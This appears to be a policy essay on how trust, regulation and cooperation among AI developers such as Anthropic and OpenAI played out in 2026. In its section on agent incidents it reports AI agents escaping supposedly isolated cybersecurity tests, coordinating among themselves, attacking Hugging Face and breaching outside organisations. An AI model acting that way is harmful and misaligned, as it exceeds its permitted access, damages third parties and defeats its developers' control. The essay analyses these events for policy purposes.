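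In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how far people carry an opinion of an AI from one task to another. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. If someone's estimate of its accuracy ended 10 points higher on one task, they began the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. They also learned from new results at only about half the rate implied by probability theory. The study involved a single AI, but if people carry opinions between different developers' models as they did between tasks, a lapse would hurt rivals less than the company at fault, and a rival with a clean record would be slow to win back the lost trust.

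Biswas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues that more closely resembles the case of rival developers. After one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

Some evidence suggests that consumers do distinguish between the companies. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports that between 35% and 37% of each major platform's users said they trusted AI in general, but that people ranked the platforms in a consistent order when comparing them. Claude's own users also trusted it much more than other people did. A lapse might therefore both lower people's trust in AI as a whole and change which company they rank highest.

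The study measured trust but not how it changed after a lapse. A better test would show one group a news report about an OpenAI incident, another group the same report with Anthropic's name instead, and a third group nothing. Everyone would then say how much they would pay for each company's model. If the OpenAI report lowered what people would pay for Claude, that would be contagion between developers. If it raised the amount, the competitive effect would be stronger than the contagion.

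### The agent incidents of 2026

A real but messy case occurred in 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

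On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. One model released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in early September. Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents, and developers had shared an outside testing contractor, Irregular.

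On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It is unclear whether the commission is investigating the whole industry because one company's agents attacked a website. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the disclosure cannot have started the investigation, though it may have made the commission more interested. Anthropic also had its own breaches to explain by the time the investigation became public.

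### Spillover or common cause

A spillover occurs when one company's conduct changes how outsiders treat another. If several companies have the same fault, outsiders may treat them all badly simply because each deserves it. Anthropic's incidents began in April, about three months before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's lapse cannot have caused them. It may have led Anthropic to disclose them, by prompting the company to search its records or by making the admission less embarrassing. Several disclosures in one summer therefore don't mean that all the lapses happened that summer.

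The shared contractor, Irregular, is another possible common cause. If a mistake in its test set-up let several companies' agents reach the internet, counting each incident as separate evidence of a careless developer would exaggerate the developers' fault. They would still be responsible for choosing the contractor and checking its work. A contractor's mistake wouldn't explain escapes from tests that a company ran by itself.

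Outsiders can reasonably think worse of one developer after a lapse at another if the two might share a fault. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that all developers test their agents in the same unsafe way. Each developer has an 80% chance of an escape if they all use the unsafe method, and a 20% chance if they don't. Before any news, the chance that Anthropic has had an escape is 50%. Once people learn that OpenAI has had one, the chance of a shared fault rises to 80%, and the chance that Anthropic has also had an escape rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

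Contagion would hurt Anthropic in this example, but nobody would be treating it unfairly. Its best response would be to let outsiders inspect its records. If evaluators such as METR found no escapes, people could stop judging Anthropic by what happened at OpenAI, though if they found some, Anthropic would have to answer for them.

A known common cause should also weaken the competitive effect. A customer who leaves OpenAI because its agents broke into another company's systems gains little by moving to Anthropic, whose models did the same. OpenAI is therefore punished less, and Anthropic has less to gain from OpenAI's trouble.

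For about ten days in late July, OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack and Anthropic had not yet disclosed any breaches. Daily sales figures from that period could help separate the effects, because customers who left Anthropic then could not have been reacting to its own disclosure. Quarterly revenue is too coarse, and neither company was publicly traded then. Anthropic's shares have traded since November, so researchers could apply Barnett and King's method to OpenAI's next lapse. If Anthropic's share price fell unusually far over the following five days, with no other news to explain it, investors would presumably expect Anthropic to lose more from contagion than it gained from customers leaving OpenAI.

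## What trust from governments and the public buys

Governments and voters decide what a developer may release and where it may build, though they act more slowly than investors, who can sell its shares within minutes of bad news. A developer can hope for lighter supervision if officials trust it and less opposition if the public does.

### Supervising lightly

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should begin by cooperating with a company and get tougher only if the company cheats. They pictured the regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the bottom, where most cases should end, followed by warnings, fines and criminal charges, with the loss of the company's licence at the top. Persuasion works because both sides know the regulator can impose harsher penalties. A regulator whose only penalty is closing a company down will rarely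 dare to use it, so the company can ignore its smaller complaints.

Trust lets a regulator spend its time where it is most needed. Suppose a regulator has 100 days a year to inspect five developers, and each day at a company adds 2 percentage points to the chance of finding a hidden lapse there. It could spend 20 days at each. If it trusts two of them, it could instead spend 5 days at each of those two and 30 at each of the others. This would raise the chance of finding a lapse by 20 percentage points at each of the other three and lower it by 30 at each of the trusted two.

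| Chance that a developer is hiding a lapse | Expected lapses found with equal inspections | Expected lapses found with lighter inspection of the trusted two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for the trusted two, 50% for the others | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 50% for the trusted two, 10% for the others | 0.52 | 0.28 |

This regulator finds about a third more lapses when its trust is well placed, but when its trust is misplaced, it misses nearly half of those it would have found. It will be slow to notice the mistake because it spends the least time where the lapses are.

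A regulator that works closely with a company also risks capture, in which it comes to serve the industry it oversees. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations and the right to sue. State attorneys general could play a similar role in American AI law.

The US federal government mostly relies on voluntary cooperation. It can also act drastically, but it has few options in between. For example, US export controls forced Anthropic to cut off access to two models on 12 June 2026, and it restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. State laws provide some of the intermediate options, so it matters a good deal whether Congress overrides them.

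### Public acceptance

Developers need land, electricity and planning permission for their data centres, and residents can hold these up. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that had been blocked or delayed by early 2025. Data centres have since become a national political issue. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many candidates had promised to address data centres.

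A reputation for safety probably earns a developer only some of this acceptance. A well-run test for biological weapons doesn't address a resident's objection to noise or a higher electricity bill. Acceptance is also hard to withdraw once the building is up, so a community has the most power over a developer when it knows the least about the developer. Developers are therefore tempted to reassure residents rather than take care, because reassurance is easier and may work just as well until the permit is granted.

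### What the polls measure

The main polls of 2025 measured different things. The Pew Research Center asked Americans about AI companies and the government, and later asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI. Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked whether safety rules were worth a delay. The public relations firm Edelman asked about trust in AI itself, as did KPMG and the University of Melbourne.

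| Poll | Place and time of survey | People surveyed | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | US, August 2024 (published April 2025) | 5,410 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Pew | Same survey | 5,410 | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% had little or none |
| Pew | 25 countries, first half of 2025 | Over 28,000 | Trust in one's own country to regulate the use of AI effectively | Median of 55%; 44% in the US |
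| Gallup | US, April to May 2025 | 3,128 | Whether government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% said yes |
| KPMG and Melbourne | 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | 48,340 | Willingness to trust AI systems; whether AI needs regulation | 46% willing; 70% said regulation was needed |
| Edelman | Brazil, China, Germany, UK and US, late 2025 | About 5,000 | Trust in AI | 87% in China, 32% in the US |

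Trust in AI, in AI companies and in a government's ability to regulate AI can rise or fall independently. A patient may take a drug made by a company she dislikes because she trusts the agency that approved it. Someone may trust a chatbot for recipes but doubt that its developer would admit to a dangerous fault. Trust in AI systems mostly reflects people's experience as users, while trust in a developer also covers conduct they cannot see.

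Wanting regulation is different from trusting the government to regulate well. In the first Pew survey, 58% of Americans worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Since 62% had little or no confidence that it would regulate well, many people must want more regulation from a government they have little confidence in. This makes sense if they trust the companies even less, or if they think poor regulation is better than none.

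Small changes in wording also matter. In the later Pew survey, 47% of Americans distrusted their country to regulate AI, while 62% had earlier lacked confidence in the government. This difference doesn't show that trust was rising, because both the question and the president had changed. All the surveys in the table came before the agent incidents of 2026. The NBC poll came after them, but a voter's answer that AI weighed heavily doesn't show which way it weighed.

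### Are the warnings a bid for capture?

David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley attribute leading developers' calls for rules to self-interest. Both have pointed out that a slowdown arranged by those developers could preserve their lead, Olson reports, and Sacks has repeatedly called the push for oversight an attempt at regulatory capture. By November 2025, a draft White House executive order made a similar charge, blaming state AI laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption*.

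The companies also have more immediate motives for warning about AI's dangers. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that the two companies gave their warnings just before the midterm elections and before both expected to sell shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from harms AI already causes, such as its use in killing people in war. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

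The charge of regulatory capture is partly about motives and partly about effects. The investor Gavin Baker accepted only the part about effects. He thought Amodei was surely sincere in calling for the industry to slow down, but he also thought the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

Companies' losses so far are a weak test of either claim. Anthropic lost Pentagon work over how the military could use Claude, not over rules for competitors. The government imposed the loss of two models in June, so that loss isn't evidence for or against Anthropic's sincerity. Even a voluntary delay could be an investment. If rules that kept competitors out were worth $10 billion a year to a developer, a delay costing $400 million would be a cheap way to argue for them.

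The rules the companies ask for are more informative. A developer seeking to shut out competitors would want rules that are expensive for small firms. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework that would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and made by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the framework included fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, which Anthropic itself would be subject to.

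If complying with such rules cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on it, at its third-quarter pace. A start-up below the thresholds would spend nothing. But a challenger whose annual revenue had just reached $500 million would spend 4%, so the burden is heaviest on a company that has only recently become large enough to compete.

The rest of Anthropic's public record doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. In 2025 Amodei argued against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that would have spared his company a lot of regulation. Later that year Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse California's SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). In explaining its endorsement, Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies and said that without the law, competition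 could push developers to cut back their safety programmes.

Gurley's point that a slowdown would freeze the leaders' advantage is harder to dismiss. If a slowdown binds every serious competitor, it tends to keep them in the order they were in when it started, whatever anyone intended. Exempting small companies would help them catch up, but only until they reached the threshold where the slowdown applied to them too.

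### Anthropic's leaked bill

The evidence from Anthropic's private lobbying is less favourable. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft was last edited on 29 September.

Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to take the case to a federal court in Washington and prove that nothing less restrictive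 would work. An order would expire after 45 days, and Wiblin notes that Commerce would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. The comparison below draws mainly on Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
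|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves; the developer may pay them if payment doesn't depend on the result | Need to meet standards and hold a licence |
| Stopping a dangerous model | A court decides, without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators | The government has its own emergency power |
| New federal safety standards | Almost no power to set them | Broad power to set them |
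| State laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Overridden | Overridden |
| State power to suspend a model | Apparently meant to end | Not removed |

The word "apparently" is needed because the bill contains a drafting mistake. One clause lists the power to halt a model among those that states would lose. But Wiblin found that nothing connects that clause to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so the bill as written would have let states keep the power.

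Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that a judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. He thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Wiblin was unsure whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent. If it didn't, a near-certain accident that killed 51 people could justify an order, but the far worse risk of extinction could not.

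Bullock was kinder to the bill than most. He called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, according to thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He also thought it improved on FRONTIER by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information. Hashim liked the bill's rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

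Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft bill on 18 October in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft translated the June framework into legal language at policymakers' request, and that its thresholds came from California law. He argued that the power to halt a model needed protection from abuse, and that courts could act quickly, as they do in workplace safety emergencies. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace law a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that AI could do irreversible damage.

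Mowshowitz also complained that an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would fall below the thresholds. That is a fair objection to the blocking power but a weaker one to the whole bill because, according to Cimino, developers would have to report any model that broke containment and got into outside systems. A court could also have stopped a developer from using a dangerous model internally, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

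The part of the draft on state law is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier public statements. In June it told Congress that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, said the draft was weaker than the June framework and in places weaker than the state laws it would replace. If he is right, the draft did not meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding state laws.

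None of this looks much like the capture Sacks describes. He attacked the draft too, arguing that its lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. But the critics' main complaint was that the bill would be too lenient on the largest developers, including Anthropic. Capture can benefit a company by making it hard to stop as well as by burdening its competitors.

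Fear of the government is at least as good an explanation as profit. Anthropic had spent the year fighting an administration that had called it a supply-chain risk, and officials could punish it again by using a broad power to halt models. Bullock and Wiblin both found that worry understandable. The worry justifies checks on Commerce, but not taking power from the states as well. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, which would have kept the judge as a safeguard without leaving one official to decide whether to sue.

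Cimino conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough." He promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also said Anthropic would reconsider the thresholds and propose ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, though he attributed the problem to communication.

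The election may matter more than the rewrite. On 19 November Trahan called for a federal law that would set minimum protections and let states keep more protective rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her party takes control of the House in January, so Anthropic will have less reason to offer Republicans limits on state rules in exchange for a bill.

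### How the other developers have lobbied

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that the governor vetoed. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt developers from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

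OpenAI has since published a blueprint for federal law that includes outside audits and tests for severe risks. A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the blueprint's requirements, though presented as a list, have to be met in order and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. In Massachusetts, OpenAI objected to safety language that Anthropic supported and recommended something closer to an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. xAI went further and sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state rewrote the law before any court ruled. Meta put $65 million into politics for the midterms, then withdrew $25 million.

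By this standard, Anthropic has publicly asked for more regulation of itself than its rivals have of themselves. But its autumn draft differs from its June framework, which is a reason to judge every developer by the legal text it circulates rather than by its essays.

Companies also deal with governments when they report incidents, not only when they lobby. Light supervision depends on prompt reports, and OpenAI was late in notifying Australia of a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Lateness doesn't prove concealment, since a company may need time to work out what happened, but officials can't limit the damage from a breach they haven't heard about. A legal deadline would remove the company's discretion over when to report. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and Anthropic's draft would have given evaluators 72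 hours to report an imminent risk.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Greg Brockman signing for OpenAI. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promised four layers of control:

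- monitoring its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed

The accord goes further than the 2023 White House commitments because it includes a board committee and a general outside audit. xAI, which did not sign the earlier commitments, has also signed it. But the accord is not a law, and it does not name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and decide what the auditor may see. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor's reports go to the board, and there is no mention of publishing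 them.

Mark Zuckerberg said the accord should give people more confidence that each developer's technology will work as intended. It would be better to wait for the audits, because a careless company could sign the accord as easily as a careful one, so a signature does not show which kind of company signed. The accord covers only persuasion, the bottom level of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, and includes no further step if persuasion fails. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the vice president presented the accord as a sign that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

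So far the accord has produced a timetable. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met the six companies on 3 December and announced the dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. It has until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards, and "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by then. The government's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around 1 February. Outsiders will have something to judge if the companies name their auditors and say what those auditors were allowed to examine, but if the companies announce only that they have auditors, the public will still have to take their word.

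## What happened to joint work after public disputes

Several of the people behind the White House accord had been attacking each other in public. Amodei had accused Altman of lying, and Musk had taken OpenAI to court and lost. By the end of September all three had backed a slower pace of frontier development, and their companies had signed the accord. This sequence is only weak evidence that quarrels between developers do little harm to cooperation, or that they help to bring it about.

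### What would count as evidence

One could find out whether a dispute deterred or encouraged joint work by comparing what the two companies did together before and after it. The depth of the work matters as well as the amount. Signing a joint statement carries little risk. Sharing data about faults and attacks gives a rival something it could exploit, and letting a rival test a company's models gives the rival evidence of mistakes that it can publish. A binding limit on training would carry the most risk, because a company could lose customers by keeping to it. If two companies used to test each other's models and now only sign letters together, their cooperation has become shallower, even if they sign many letters.

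Joint work can also change for reasons unrelated to the dispute. Suppose two developers run four joint projects one year, have a public dispute, and run three the next year. If similar pairs without a dispute went from four projects to two, perhaps because a court ruling had made their lawyers more cautious, then the disputing pair ran one more project than expected, even though its own drop would suggest that the dispute deterred joint work. Hardly any such comparisons are possible in frontier AI, because there are so few developers and a new law or a bad incident affects all of them at once.

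People at AI companies differ in what they can commit to joint work. Executives control a company's money, models and staff, so a quarrel between them could end a joint project. Researchers can run experiments with a rival's researchers only if their managers allow it, but they may go on doing so while their chief executive insults the rival. Employees can sign a letter or court brief on their own, but their signatures don't bind their employers, so a letter supporting a rival doesn't mean that the two companies are cooperating.

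### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body for safety research and good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders and several philanthropic donors put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A member could, for example, warn the others about a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards on several companies' models.

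Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety, but only two years later the two companies helped set up the Forum together. Five days earlier, all four founding companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards. Government pressure explains the Forum's creation at least as well as trust between its members does.

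Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model) by Chinese competitors. This was weeks after Amodei and Altman had fallen out over the Pentagon, so it is fairly good evidence that their quarrel did not stop the companies from exchanging data. But distillation threatens the sales of all three, so they had a reason to cooperate on it even if none of them cared about safety. A harder test would be whether a member shares a fault in its own model that its competitors could use against it. Outsiders can't count such reports before and after a quarrel because what members share is mostly confidential.

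### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in February 2024, claiming that they had broken a founding promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity and not for profit. He dropped the suit in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. OpenAI replied that he was trying to hold back a competitor to his own company, xAI. In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, which the company completed that October. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the case didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

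OpenAI and xAI had little joint work to lose. xAI was not a founder of the Forum, but the lawsuit can't explain that, because Musk hadn't yet sued OpenAI when the Forum began. In May 2024, while his first suit was still in court, both companies signed the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks. In September 2026, four months after the verdict, both signed the White House accord. So a lawsuit doesn't rule out signing the same document, but governments organised both of these, and neither company had to give the other anything.

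The suit may have deterred deeper cooperation even if no record shows it. While two companies are in court, their lawyers would probably advise researchers not to exchange test results with the other side, even if the researchers get on well, because anything they write could become evidence. If OpenAI and xAI tested each other's models now that the trial is over, that would suggest the case had been one of the obstacles.

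Musk's companies also deal with competitors when a contract protects both sides. In May 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic was renting a data centre from him. A court will enforce a lease, so a tenant needs much less trust in its landlord than a company that slows down needs in its rivals.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The deepest known cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic was in early summer 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Each gave the other access through its API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model, and relaxed some of the outer safeguards so that the tests would measure the model's own behaviour. They published their findings on 27 August.

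Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3, a model trained to reason at length, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. Except for o3, every model tested from either company had some tendency to flatter users.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) less well than o3 did. On questions designed to catch models making things up, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

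These results are better evidence of good faith than a joint statement would be. A company that wanted only to embarrass a competitor would not have reported that the competitor's model behaved as well as its own. OpenAI also learned something that its own tests might have missed, since companies tend to test for faults they have already thought of.

On 1 August, after the joint tests but before their results were published, WIRED reported that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its programming tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5, and that this broke terms forbidding customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder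 of OpenAI, later told TechCrunch that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the joint tests.

The tests were already over by the time of the dispute, so it can't have deterred them. But Anthropic and OpenAI still published together four weeks later, which is modest evidence that they could keep a commercial quarrel apart from safety work. That separation works only while they agree on which uses are commercial and which are for safety. A test of how well Claude finds flaws in software, for example, could help OpenAI both measure a danger and build a better coding model. If relations got worse, Anthropic could start treating such borderline requests as commercial, and joint testing would shrink without either company announcing an end to it.

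### Advertisements, a photograph and a Pentagon contract

In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements attacking OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. In one, according to the Los Angeles Times, a short man asks an AI trainer for help with his stomach muscles, and the trainer breaks off to sell him insoles that will make him look taller. Altman called the advertisements "clearly dishonest" and said Anthropic served "an expensive product to rich people." Later that month, at a summit in India, the leaders on stage joined hands with Prime Minister Narendra Modi for a photograph, but Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, raised their fists instead.

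Neither episode is useful evidence about joint work. The advertisements were about how a chatbot should make money, and the photograph showed an awkward moment between two men. No known project between the companies began or ended because of either.

The stakes were higher in the Pentagon dispute. Murgia reports that when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, OpenAI signed its own contract within hours, and Google followed. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI seemed to have agreed to terms Anthropic had rejected, although OpenAI says it negotiated its own safeguards. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies," and accused Altman of offering "dictator-style praise to Trump." Altman, apparently in reply, said it was "bad for society"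 when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

If OpenAI and Google had refused the same terms, the Pentagon would have had fewer suppliers to turn to and more reason to compromise. OpenAI's contract is the clearest case of one developer's caution helping another win business. But if the companies had agreed beforehand to refuse, they would have risked breaking competition law, which can bar competitors from jointly declining to supply a customer. OpenAI took the contract but said publicly that the government should not label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

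Some of its employees went further. Within hours of Anthropic's lawsuits in March, more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting the company. Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*, count nearly 50 signers two weeks later. The signers argued that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and found another supplier, and that punishing Anthropic would "chill open deliberation" about the risks of AI. They also agreed with Anthropic's limits, because they thought current systems could not reliably choose targets without a human. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees had already signed a letter urging their managers to refuse the same two uses. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's contract.

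The brief is good evidence that some staff will support a rival while their chief executives trade insults. It is also the only case here in which a dispute clearly produced joint work, since there would have been no brief without the dispute. But in court Anthropic's opponent was the government, so the employees were not siding with Anthropic against their own companies there. They also signed in a personal capacity, and OpenAI kept its contract. The signers were few. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees, so even if all 50 signers had worked there, they would have been about one in 80.

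Microsoft filed a separate brief, which carries more weight than one from individuals because the company is accountable for it. Microsoft asked the court to suspend the designation and hoped for a negotiated settlement, which it thought possible because the Pentagon had reached terms with OpenAI. It had its own reasons to file, since it is a military contractor that also works with Anthropic. It said that every company dealing with the Pentagon would otherwise have to plan for the same risk. This shared interest in predictable customers doesn't require developers to trust each other.

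### From the July letter to the September endorsements

In July 2026 senior employees of several developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement acknowledging how strongly competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. In September Amodei used the phrase for his own essay and linked to the letter's website. Staff at competing companies had therefore stated the idea two months before their chief executives endorsed it. It is less clear whether they persuaded anyone. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: the acceleration of AI research since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Employees would have had the same worries.

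His essay appeared just after a quarrel over a famous unsolved problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI claimed to have solved it after spending millions of dollars and using about 10,000 AI agents. Murgia reports that a New York mathematician and a collaborator at Anthropic had also been close to a solution, and that the argument over credit spoiled what should have been a celebration.

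Altman still endorsed the essay on the day it came out. According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, he said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. Three days before the essay, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. If OpenAI was already moving in this direction, the quarrel over mathematics neither stopped nor caused the move. The July incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic are much more likely causes, and they would have put pressure on both companies even if relations between them had been excellent.

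Amodei's essay was partly a criticism of OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. But he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if the attack had been its own. Altman could agree with that without accepting that OpenAI was uniquely careless. He might have responded differently if Amodei had blamed OpenAI alone.

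OpenAI and Anthropic then acted mostly in parallel. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea", and each company made its own arrangements to admit them. Both also said they would keep training new models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to further cooperation. The second step in Amodei's plan, common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, needed an agreement between companies and probably help from governments. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

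Rivalry may be the reason one developer copies another's safety practice. In a passage from a later essay, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterward. This is his own account, and Mowshowitz points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices. If Amodei is right, though, competition can spread a practice between companies that don't talk to each other. It works only for practices that recruits can see and that each company can adopt by itself, which rules out a common limit on training.

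### Two proposals on the same day

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a basis for common limits. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and set out five principles for a federal law. A few hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

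Amodei wants to rely mainly on law. According to Mynavi News's summary of his principles, developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they started training it, when they started using it internally, and before they released it. A government agency or a licensed outside body would test the models, and officials could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators and would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Officials could also stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain capability level if its safeguards had not kept up.

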